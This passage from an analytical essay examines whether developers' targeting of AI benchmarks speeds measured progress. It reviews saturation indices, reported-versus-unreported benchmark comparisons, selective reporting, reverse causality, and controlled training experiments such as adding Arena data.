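Laboratories have records that would answer many of these questions. Evaluation logs show when a team first ran a benchmark, how often, and on which versions of a model. They would show when targeting began much better than the date of a launch table does. But the number of runs would still be a poor measure of how strongly the team targeted the benchmark. Suppose a laboratory runs two tests 400 times each in a year. The first runs automatically and nobody acts on the results, while engineers keep or drop 60 training changes because of results on the second. Only notes on why the team kept each change would reveal this difference.

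Spending on training environments comes closer to measuring the amount of effort, because it is recorded in money and has dates attached. It should include staff time and computing as well as payments to outside suppliers. The main difficulty is deciding which benchmark the money was for. An environment for fixing bugs can raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and other tests, and the company may have bought it for its customers rather than for any test. Spending may therefore be a better measure of work on an ability than of work on one benchmark.

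Lists of training data would show whether a model trained on a benchmark's tasks or close copies of them, so an auditor could check a developer's denial. None of these records would show how fast the ability would have improved without targeting. A laboratory could find this out for its own model by training two otherwise identical models, one with the benchmark's data and one without. It could publish the two scores without revealing anything else about its training.

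## Studies that compared benchmarks with high and low attention

Researchers have compared how well models do on benchmarks with how much attention the benchmarks get, using public counts of submissions, citations and appearances in developers' reports. A 2019 survey reported the most progress on the most popular benchmarks, while studies from 2025 and 2026 found no statistically significant effect. None of them measured how fast an ability improved, so they are weaker evidence about whether targeting speeds progress than they first appear.

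### Submissions and the gap to human scores

In *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, Storks, Gao and Chai (2019) surveyed benchmarks that test whether a program can work out what a text leaves unsaid. For example, if Jack needs money, shakes his piggy bank and is disappointed to hear nothing, a human reader knows that the bank is empty. Storks and colleagues compared the number of submissions to each benchmark with the gap between human and machine scores. They found the most progress on the most popular benchmarks and no pattern among those with few submissions.

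Targeting could explain this, but so could the size of the datasets. Most of the surveyed benchmarks from before 2015 were small, while some later ones had more than 100,000 examples, enough for deep learning. The first Winograd Schema Challenge, which tested whether a system could tell what a pronoun refers to, had 60 test questions, whereas its successor WinoGrande has nearly 44,000 examples. A large dataset attracts teams that train neural networks and gives the networks enough to learn from, so size contributes to both submissions and progress.

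The gap between machine and human scores also depends on how far behind machines started. Suppose they begin 40 points behind on one test and 10 points behind on another, and gain 8 points on each in a year. The gaps are then 32 and 2 points, although progress was equally fast. If the test with the smaller gap happens to have more submissions, it will look as if the submissions narrowed the gap.

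Score inflation may also explain some of the small gaps. Storks and colleagues cite studies that found statistical biases in these datasets, which models can use as shortcuts. They say it is debatable how much real progress the high scores reflect.

Spillover could instead hide part of an effect. Models trained first on SocialIQA, a set of 45,000 questions about social situations, beat the previous records on two much smaller tests, including the Winograd Schema Challenge. Progress on those two tests came partly from another benchmark's data, so counting only the submissions to them would understate the work behind that progress.

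### An index of how closely the top models are bunched

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied why benchmarks saturate, and treated attention as one possible cause. A saturated benchmark is one on which the best models score near the ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. The researchers calculated an index of saturation in four steps:

1. Take the best and the fifth-best score on the benchmark's leaderboard, s₁ and s₅, as shares between 0 and 1.
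2. Estimate the uncertainty of the difference between them, SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n), where n is the number of test items.
3. Divide the difference by its uncertainty, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
4. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best models is small compared with the uncertainty in their scores, and close to 0 when it is large. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model (o3) scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The uncertainty is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 and above as high saturation, and 0.9 and above as very high.

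The usual formula for the uncertainty divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of n so that the number of items would not dominate the index. As a result, MATH-500 counts as a test with only about 22 questions. With the usual formula, the uncertainty would be 0.7 points and S would be 0.14, which they would class as low saturation. The table shows five of their results.

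| Benchmark | Test items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | high |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | low |

LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the models' scores are close together but below the test's ceiling, and may diverge again when methods improve. The index doesn't distinguish stagnation from saturation, since it uses the best observed score in place of the true ceiling. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9.

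The index doesn't measure speed either, and progress can even lower it. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the best and fifth-best models score 80% and 78%. The index is 0.96. If the leading developer then targets the test and reaches 90% while the fifth-best model stays at 78%, the index drops to 0.18. Targeting by one developer has produced fast progress and a less saturated benchmark. An analyst who expects targeting to cause saturation is assuming that most leading developers target the same benchmarks.

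Attention can also raise the index without any progress, because popular benchmarks have results for more models. Suppose models average 75% on a 1,000-item test, and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. Among 10 models, the best will lead the fifth-best by 4.2 points on average, and the index will be about 0.85. Among 100 models with the same spread of scores, the lead shrinks to about 2.5 points and the index rises to about 0.94. Attention and saturation would therefore be positively correlated even if targeting had no effect.

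The study's data would allow a more direct test. They include each benchmark's release date, the best score in its original paper, and the names and scores of the current top five models, which is enough to estimate how fast scores rose. GPQA Diamond went from 38.8% in November 2023 to 87.7% with Grok 4, released about 20 months later, a gain of 29 percentage points a year. MATH-500 went from 6.9% in March 2021 to 99.2% with o3 about four years later, or 23 points a year. In log-odds, however, MATH-500 rose faster, at 1.8 a year compared with 1.5 for GPQA Diamond, so the test would have to report both scales.

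### Three measures of attention on 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports. They then added two candidates from a search of highly cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. They excluded tests that involve images or sound and tests without good leaderboard data. A team of 23 researchers recorded the traits of the remaining 60.

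Benchmarks with more citations tended to have a higher index, but older benchmarks have had more time to collect citations. After adjusting for age, the researchers found no significant association between the index and any of their three measures of attention. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the same three correlations as the February 2026 preprint.

| Measure of attention | Correlation with the index, adjusted for age | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
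|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.47 |
| Growth in citations | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.16 to 0.40 |
| Appearances in developers' reports | 0.05 | 0.73 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this far from zero if there were no true correlation. The intervals, which are not from the paper, are calculated from the correlations by assuming that each one covers about 50 benchmarks. That number fits the published p-values better than 60 does. Some benchmarks may have lacked data. AIME 2025, for example, has no paper to cite.

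These results are evidence against a very strong link, because a sample of this size would be unlikely to give a correlation of 0.22 if the true correlation between citations and the index were 0.6. But the best estimate is positive, and the interval for citations includes correlations large enough to matter a great deal, so the p-value of 0.12 is not evidence that attention has no effect.

### What 50 or 60 benchmarks can detect

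By a common standard, a study is large enough if it has an 80% chance of detecting the effect it tests for. A study of 60 benchmarks meets that standard only if the true correlation is at least 0.35, and a study of 50 only if it is at least 0.39. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study of 50 benchmarks has less than a 30% chance of detecting it.

| Benchmarks in the study | Smallest correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
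|---|---|
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.20 |

Even a large acceleration effect can produce a correlation below these limits. In the earlier example of a noisy proxy, where one standard deviation of dose adds 0.20 a year, the true dose correlates with progress at 0.37 and the proxy at only 0.26. A study of 50 or 60 benchmarks will miss the proxy's correlation about half the time. That rate assumes the study measures speed perfectly, which a saturation index does not.

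The rule that a benchmark must appear in five reports makes an effect harder to find, because it removes most low-dose benchmarks, as a five-release threshold did with the 2025 launch tables. If the correlation across all benchmarks were 0.40 and the selected ones varied only half as much in dose, the correlation among the selected ones would be 0.21, because luck and other influences would still vary as much as before. The rule directly restricts appearances in reports, which may be one reason that measure has the smallest correlation of the three. The benchmarks that the researchers added to fill gaps did not have to meet the rule, so they may have restored some of the lost variation in dose.

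Keeping a benchmark's questions private prevents developers from training on them, which could slow saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the index between private and public benchmarks and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private. With groups of 8 and 52, a difference would have an 80% chance of being detected only if it exceeded one standard deviation of the index, so the data don't show whether secrecy has a substantial benefit or none.

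### Why adjusting for age is a problem

Analysts have to adjust for a benchmark's age, because models have had more time to improve on older benchmarks whether or not anyone targeted them. But total attention also grows with age, so this adjustment removes some of the difference in total attention between benchmarks.

Adjusting for a benchmark's age can make the effect of attention much harder to detect. Suppose the index has a correlation of 0.40 with the total attention a benchmark has received, and age has no effect of its own. If age accounts for half the variance in total attention, adjusting for it lowers the correlation to 0.29. A study of 50 benchmarks would probably detect a correlation of 0.40 but would miss one of 0.29 about half the time. The adjusted correlation reflects the effect of getting more attention than other benchmarks of the same age.

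Akhtar and colleagues conclude that maturity and cumulative exposure explain saturation better than measures of adoption do. They suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed target compresses the differences between leading models. They may well be right, but a link between age and saturation isn't enough to establish this, because general progress also saturates older benchmarks. For example, if a benchmark has a slope of 2 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues and the best model scores 50% at release, a rise in general capability of 0.55 units a year will bring the best score to 96% after three years without any targeting.

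The evidence for an effect of age is also fairly thin. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant either, so it would be inconsistent to accept age as a cause and dismiss citations for lack of significance.

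In a regression that included all the traits, age and the number of test items had the most consistent associations with the index. Larger tests appeared less saturated, partly because the number of items is in the formula for the index. If MATH-500 had 5,000 problems instead of 500 and every model kept the same score, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.76. The regression accounts for 88% of the variance in the index, but it uses many traits to explain only 60 benchmarks, so this figure probably overstates how well it would predict the saturation of other benchmarks.

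### Capability on reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to test whether models look better on benchmarks that developers work on. They labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) had ever publicly reported a score on it. This is the loosest possible threshold, since one score in a blog post, paper or video is enough. It puts 26 of the 41 benchmarks on their list in the high-attention group.

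The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later to make the groups more similar. That left nine reported benchmarks. Going by the release dates in the paper, these are Aider polyglot, Cybench, FrontierMath, LiveBench, OSWorld, OTIS Mock AIME, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and VideoMME. The researchers compared these nine with the ten unreported benchmarks that had results for the most models.

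The capability scale has no natural zero point or unit, so to compare separate fits for the two groups, the researchers gave both groups one benchmark in common, the anchor:

1. Choose one of the benchmarks as the anchor and fix its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.
2. Add the anchor to the group it doesn't already belong to.
3. Estimate every model's capability from the reported group, and again from the unreported group.
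4. Subtract the unreported estimate from the reported one for each model and average over the models.
5. Repeat with every other benchmark as the anchor and average the results.

Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues equate this with a sixth of a year of progress, but they don't say which rate of progress they used. Their main estimate of 0.55 units a year would give 0.22 of a year, or about two and a half months, while their faster rate for the period since April 2024, 0.69 units a year, would give roughly a sixth. They also describe 19 benchmarks in the appendix but average over 20 anchors, without explaining the difference.

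Either conversion is rough, because changing the anchor can change the size of a unit. If a benchmark has a slope of 2 on the original scale, using it as the anchor sets its slope to 1 and doubles every difference in capability. The researchers mention no correction for this in the appendix, but in a separate check they found that changing the anchor barely altered the capability estimates, so the problem may be small.

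To find out whether 0.12 could be due to chance, they ran a permutation test, which repeats the comparison with random groups. For each anchor, they split the remaining benchmarks at random into two equal groups 100 times, each time adding the anchor to both groups and calculating the difference in capability. The p-value is the share of random splits that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, with an average of 0.22, so random groups often differed by as much as the reported and unreported ones. The 20 p-values aren't independent, because they all come from the same scores.

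An average p-value of 0.22 also gives a rough idea of the precision. If the test counts differences in both directions and the random differences follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.12 units with this p-value implies a standard error of about 0.10. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.31 units. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.27 units, which is half a year of progress. If the test counts differences in only one direction, the estimate is even less precise.

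### A shared gain would not show up

A more basic problem is that this test can miss an acceleration effect. If targeting made every model perform as if it were 0.30 units more capable on every reported benchmark, and had no effect on the unreported ones, the test should show a difference of 0.30 but would show almost none.

If the anchor is a reported benchmark, its difficulty stays fixed at 0, so its raised scores make every model look 0.30 units more capable in both groups. The fitting procedure can still match the models' lower scores on the other benchmarks in the unreported group by treating those benchmarks as 0.30 units harder. If the anchor is an unreported benchmark, both groups give the correct capability, and the procedure treats the reported benchmarks as 0.30 units easier. In both cases the two estimates are equal, apart from a small effect of the penalty on large values.

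As in the earlier example, steeper slopes can absorb a shared gain that grows over time. The 0.12 can therefore only come from gains that differ between models, from the penalty or from noise. This makes the test more useful for finding an individual model that is unusually strong on reported benchmarks, which is closer to its original purpose of detecting benchmark gaming. If all the leading developers target the same tests and improve by similar amounts, the result would be near zero however much they gained.

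A significant difference would also have been hard to interpret. The reported group consists largely of tests of programming, mathematics and computer use, skills that developers have commercial reasons to improve. The unreported benchmarks from the same period include a writing test, the video game Factorio and GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognise places in images. Models might have done better on the reported group because developers built them for paying customers, or because the scores were inflated.

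Comparing the speed of progress in the two groups would address the question more directly, but the estimates would be noisy. Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random selection of benchmarks from their full dataset and re-estimated the yearly rise in capability. 95% of the 100 estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. If the choice of benchmarks alone can change the estimated rate by about 0.2 units a year, an acceleration effect of 0.1 units a year would be very hard to detect with nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other.

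## How progress drives attention, and what that does to the comparison

Comparing heavily and lightly targeted benchmarks measures the effect of targeting only if progress doesn't affect the amount of targeting. But developers, researchers and journalists all respond to how fast scores change, which can bias the estimate in either direction.

### Developers see the scores before they choose what to publish

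A developer knows how its new model did on each test before it writes the launch post. Baack and colleagues describe the benchmarks in launch posts as a curated subset of those developers run. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), notes that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used to launch Claude 3. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Anthropic's best model on the other four, but has no scores to check. *GardenBench* (2026) says that developers can still withhold weaker results.

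This kind of selection can create a large false effect. Suppose targeting does nothing, and yearly progress across benchmarks follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If developers' launch tables highlight the half of the benchmarks that progressed most, those will average 0.66 and the rest 0.34. An analyst who uses the launch tables as the measure of targeting will find an effect of 0.32, even though every published score is accurate.

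The bias is smaller if developers choose tests on which they beat their rivals, because a model can lead on a test without having gained much on it. But selective reporting can make even a worthless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrated this with a deliberately useless method for classifying data recorded over time. The paper reported results on only 20 hand-picked datasets, and the method beat the standard one on all of them.

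The Heckman model, a standard statistical correction for selective reporting, jointly estimates whether a result gets reported and what its score is. It also estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two, which is positive if reported results are better than expected. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied the model to results from Papers With Code. The correlation was 0.87 for reporting on one image dataset and −0.90 for machine translation. In 8 of the 13 fits, it reached the limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. The correction needs a variable that affects reporting but not scores, such as a conference's page limit, and the researchers had none.

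### Fast progress attracts press, money and submissions

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how high scores can attract resources. Journalists cover changes in scores, funders put money into companies that score well, and developers adjust their training. The researchers built these responses into a simulation with six developers, so it can't show how strong the responses are in reality. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses.

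The evidence about leaderboard submissions is more direct. Dehghani and colleagues observe that other teams quickly reuse a leading model's code, trained weights and settings. Teams also copy tricks. For example, after researchers found that training first on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, helped on two other language tests, this became common practice.

A breakthrough makes the next submission easier. If a team sets a record in January and 50 others submit variations of its system by December, yearly data will show a year with many submissions and fast progress. Most of the progress came before those 50 submissions, but an analyst could easily conclude that the submissions produced it. Citations have the same problem, since papers that build on the record will tend to cite the benchmark. Both problems bias the estimated effect of targeting on progress upward.

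### Developers drop tests that their models have nearly solved

Progress on a benchmark can also reduce how strongly developers target it. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected benchmark results from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. It also estimated how much room for improvement each benchmark had left, measured as roughly one minus the average score, with stronger models given more weight.

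| Benchmark | Models that reported it | Room for improvement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61 | 0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 0.17 |
| BrowseComp | 36 | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 0.09 |
| ZeroBench (very hard image puzzles) | 6 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | 4 | 0.17 |

GSM8K and HumanEval fit the idea that developers drop nearly solved tests, but AIME 2025 was the most reported benchmark in the table despite having little room for improvement. Some of those reports may predate its high scores. Across all 158 benchmarks in the study, adoption correlated only weakly with room for improvement.

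Zhu and colleagues also found that seven older, saturated tests appeared less often in recent reports, while five current ones remained in use. The result for the current tests is circular, because the researchers chose them partly for still being in recent reports. The decline of the older tests is better evidence, but saturation may not be the only cause. Agarwal and Jain point out that a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

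The direction of the bias depends on the period over which an analyst measures progress. Models went from failing most of MATH-500 to nearly solving it in about four years, and by August 2026 the leading developers had dropped it from their launch tables, so its 2026 dose is zero. Comparing that dose with the very large total gain biases the estimate down, while comparing it with progress in 2026 alone, when there was almost none, biases the estimate up.

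### Benchmark authors look for tasks that models fail

Benchmark authors have good reason to avoid tasks that current models can do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a benchmark at launch. It also reports advice from SWE-bench creator Ofir Press to write questions so hard that even a much better model would score zero.

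As a result, the benchmarks with low scores are mostly new. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found 25 benchmarks on which no model in its survey had reached 80%. Of these, 15 came out in 2025, 8 in 2024, and 2 before 2023.

Selecting tasks that models fail can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a benchmark's creators test a model once on 1,000 candidate tasks. The model can never solve 500 of them and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others. The creators discard the 250 or so that it solves and publish the remaining 750. The model's score on the published test is 0%, but if they run the same model again, it will solve about 125 tasks and score 17%. If the new benchmark also attracts developers, this false gain biases the estimate of targeting's effect upward.

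Hard tasks can also bias the comparison downward. Scores near zero tend to rise slowly at first, even when ability is growing steadily. If many developers adopt a difficult test immediately, heavy targeting will coincide with slow progress in percentage points. If they wait until scores begin to rise, the bias is upward.

### Common causes

Controls can remove the bias from a common cause, unlike the bias from reverse causality, provided that the analyst can measure the cause well.

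Commercial value is the most obvious one. It biases the estimate upward, as in the earlier example where it created a false effect of 0.18. But it can't explain all the attention benchmarks receive. Four of the 15 most popular benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' ranking for 2025 are competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and MATH), which few customers pay for.

These tests do have short answers that a computer can check, which makes the tests cheap to run and similar tasks easy to use in reinforcement learning. Abilities with checkable answers would therefore tend to get a higher dose and improve faster even if developers ignored the tests, which again biases the estimate upward.

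There is only indirect evidence that tasks attract attention because they are easy to check. In *Harder Than the Task* (2026), Barres, Barton and colleagues used a language model to classify 522 prominent benchmarks from industry indices, conference papers and developers' reports. Only 118 (23%) were described as including any of six conditions typical of work in organisations, such as information spread across several sources or decisions that need approval. Even GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which are meant to measure economically valuable work, included none.

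Tests with such conditions do exist. The researchers also examined 523 conference papers about organisational or game-based benchmarks. Of these, 77% claimed at least one of the conditions, and 48 of the 523 were also on the prominent list. It is hard to say whether 48 is low without the same figure for other kinds of benchmark. Barres and colleagues did not classify benchmarks by how easily a computer can check the answers, though they note that tests involving other people are harder to score reliably. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which sells evaluation and training data to AI developers, so they may have a commercial interest in new kinds of test.

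Another common cause is how close models already are to being able to do the task. Developers have little to show on a test where every model scores zero, and only six models in the table above reported ZeroBench. Meanwhile, general progress raises scores fastest in the middle of the range. Take a benchmark with a slope of 2 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, on which the best model starts at 5%. If general capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the score goes

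- from 5% to 14% in the first year,
- from 32% to 59% in the third,
- from 81% to 93% in the fifth.

If developers report the test mostly in the middle years, targeting will seem to have tripled the rate of progress between the first year and the third. This false effect disappears in log-odds, where the score rises by 1.1 every year.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) suggests that this pattern is common. In its data on 39 models and 14 benchmarks, the best scores on all major benchmarks rose between 2020 and 2025 but approached the ceiling at different times. Using log-odds helps only if real benchmarks follow the smooth curve in the example.

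### When dose and progress affect each other

Two equations can represent reverse causality:

g = bT + e

T = dg + v

As before, g is yearly progress, T is the dose and b is the acceleration effect, but g and T are now measured as differences from their averages. The new number, d, is how much the dose changes when progress is one unit faster. It is positive if developers mainly highlight tests on which they gained, and negative if they mainly drop tests that are nearly solved. The errors e and v stand for everything else that affects progress and the dose. For simplicity, we assume they are independent and each have a variance of 1.

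Substituting each equation into the other gives

g = (e + bv)/(1 − bd)

T = (v + de)/(1 − bd)

The slope of a regression of g on T is their covariance divided by the variance of T. The covariance is (b + d)/(1 − bd)² and the variance is (1 + d²)/(1 − bd)², so

fitted slope = (b + d)/(1 + d²)

| True effect (b) | Effect of progress on dose (d) | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
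| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.08 |

The first two rows give the same slope, although targeting speeds progress in one and has no effect in the other. In the last row, targeting has the same true effect as in the first, but the slope is slightly negative. A common cause can also produce the slope of 0.40 seen in the first two rows, as happens when b and d are both zero and the errors have a correlation of 0.4.

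So neither a positive slope nor a flat one shows whether targeting speeds progress. If d is negative, targeting could have a real effect even though Akhtar and colleagues and Ho and colleagues found statistically insignificant results.

Adding benchmarks only makes the estimate of the wrong slope more precise. The data provide three numbers: the variance of progress, the variance of the dose and their covariance. But in practice the model has four unknowns, which are b, d and the variances of the two errors. A common cause adds a fifth.

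Knowing even just the sign of d would help. As long as bd is below 1, the slope is too high when d is positive and too low when d is negative, so an analyst who knew that d was positive could treat the slope as an upper limit on the true effect. But developers both highlight gains, which would make d positive, and drop nearly solved tests, which would make it negative. The sign is therefore unclear, and it may differ between launch tables and citations.

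### Measuring the dose first

The most common way to address reverse causality is to measure the dose before the progress, for example by comparing the dose in 2025 with progress in 2026. Gains made in 2026 then can't directly affect the dose. This keeps an analyst from crediting a launch table with gains that the developer had already seen when it chose what to report.

But progress in one year often resembles progress in the year before. Suppose that targeting has no effect, d is 0.5, and progress in 2025 and 2026 has a correlation of 0.6. Fast progress in 2025 then raises the 2025 dose and also predicts fast progress in 2026. The regression gives a slope of 0.24 (0.5 × 0.6/1.25). This is less than the 0.40 from comparing dose and progress in the same year, but the true effect is zero.

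Developers may also target a benchmark more because they expect progress on it. In November 2025, a laboratory might find that an unreleased model is improving quickly at using a web browser. It starts tracking a browsing benchmark, buys more tasks like those in it, and releases the model the next spring. The targeting increases before the public gain, but it increases because the laboratory expects that gain. The order of events therefore doesn't show that targeting caused the progress.

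Even imperfect forecasts can create a sizeable bias. If developers can predict half of the variance in next year's progress, and their dose rises by 0.5 for each unit of progress they expect, the estimated slope will be 0.22 even if targeting has no effect. Using an earlier dose helps only if developers could not yet foresee the gain, and outsiders don't know when developers began to foresee it. Anticipation can also bias the estimate down if laboratories stop working on a test they expect to be solved soon.

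### Controlling for past progress

An analyst can also compare benchmarks that progressed equally fast in the past. In the example with a correlation of 0.6 between years, controlling for 2025 progress removes the false slope of 0.24 if the analyst measures that progress exactly. If noise makes up half the variance in the measurement and doesn't affect the next year's measured gain, a slope of 0.13 remains.

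Past progress is often noisy because a top score is partly luck, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) also points out. If a January record is 3 points too high, the previous year's gain looks 3 points too large and the next year's gain looks 3 points too small. When the lucky record also attracts attention, the dose rises just before progress seems to slow, which biases the estimate down. Controlling for past progress corrects this if people were responding to the published score. It works less well if developers knew from repeated private tests how good the models actually were.

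The control removes only the part of a laboratory's forecast that outsiders could also have made from past scores. The laboratory can still anticipate progress from its results on unreleased models, which aren't public.

Controlling for last year's progress can also remove a real effect. Suppose developers began to target a group of benchmarks two years ago, which raised progress from 0.50 to 0.70 a year, and have targeted them equally strongly since. Progress was 0.70 both last year and this year, so last year's progress fully predicts this year's. The regression will estimate that targeting has no effect, even though targeting still adds 0.20 a year.

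### Using independently run scores

Outside testers can check whether developers publish accurate scores. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond with eight developers, comparing the published score of the best model it had tested from each with its own result.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
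| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.32 to 0.95. For a single model, only a difference of about 4 to 6 points or more would have been significant. Excluding Mistral, whose published score came from a third party, the developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. That gap is about one standard error, so it could be chance. It is also small compared with the rise of about 29 points a year in the best GPQA Diamond score.

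Larger gaps do occur. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* adds that prompt choice usually matters little for current reasoning models on simple tests like GPQA Diamond, but can matter a lot on tests of agents.

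Epoch AI's comparison tests whether the scores are accurate, not how developers choose which benchmarks to report. Epoch AI picked the benchmark itself, so the results don't cover tests that developers ran and left out. Mistral had not published a GPQA Diamond score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed, and the omission was not part of the comparison. A developer could pass this test on every score it publishes and still highlight only the benchmarks on which it gained most, as in the example with a false effect of 0.32.

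Independent scores solve more of the problem if one organisation runs every model on every benchmark, whether or not the developers reported a result. Developers then can't choose which scores enter the outcome data. Existing data fall well short of this. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in its capability index, 13 of which Epoch runs itself, counting old and new versions separately.

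For *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Zhu collected 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Third-party leaderboards produced 33.9% of them, developers 26.0% and Epoch AI 23.3%, while the other 16.8% had no clear source. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models, but only 19% on the others. Dropping developers' scores would therefore remove a larger share of the data from the benchmarks that analysts need to follow progress over several years.

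Outside testers also have limited money and may prefer benchmarks that already get attention. Even with a complete set of independent scores, developers could still choose how strongly to target each benchmark based on the progress they expect. To remove that bias, the benchmarks they target would have to be chosen by something unrelated to expected progress, such as a random draw.

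## Experiments that set the dose, and designs for real benchmarks

Outside researchers cannot randomly assign which benchmarks the leading laboratories target, but they can choose how much benchmark-like data goes into models they train themselves. If they fix this dose before seeing any scores, neither progress nor commercial value can influence it. Any difference in scores between otherwise identical models is then due to the data or to chance.

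### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues, who counted the private variants on Chatbot Arena, also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena's conversations. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times on equal numbers of examples, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of them from Arena and the rest from a general mix of training data. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, 500 demanding questions from Arena users. MMLU was the unrelated test.

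| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 0.64 points per percentage point of Arena data up to 30%, and by only 0.18 points after that. Comparing only the two higher doses would have missed most of the gain.

Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU scores that the gains are highly specific to Arena. That may be right, but MMLU consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and conversations are unlikely to teach a model many new facts. A second test of open-ended conversation would have shown more clearly whether the model had become better at answering people in general or only Arena's users. Some of the gain could also come from repeated questions, since 7.3% of the prompts that Arena users sent in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

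### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used extra training to find out why newer models score higher. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what a test requires to shape training, for example by adding question-and-answer data, without using the test's own items. The researchers regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

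Researchers divided 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023. At the same training compute, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. The newer models' lead almost vanished after the researchers gave every model the same extra training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

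As a check, they created a similar lead themselves. They gave copies of the older models some extra training, compared them with the originals, and then trained both groups on the task.

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models over older ones, after equal extra training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra training over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
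| The same two groups, after equal extra training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

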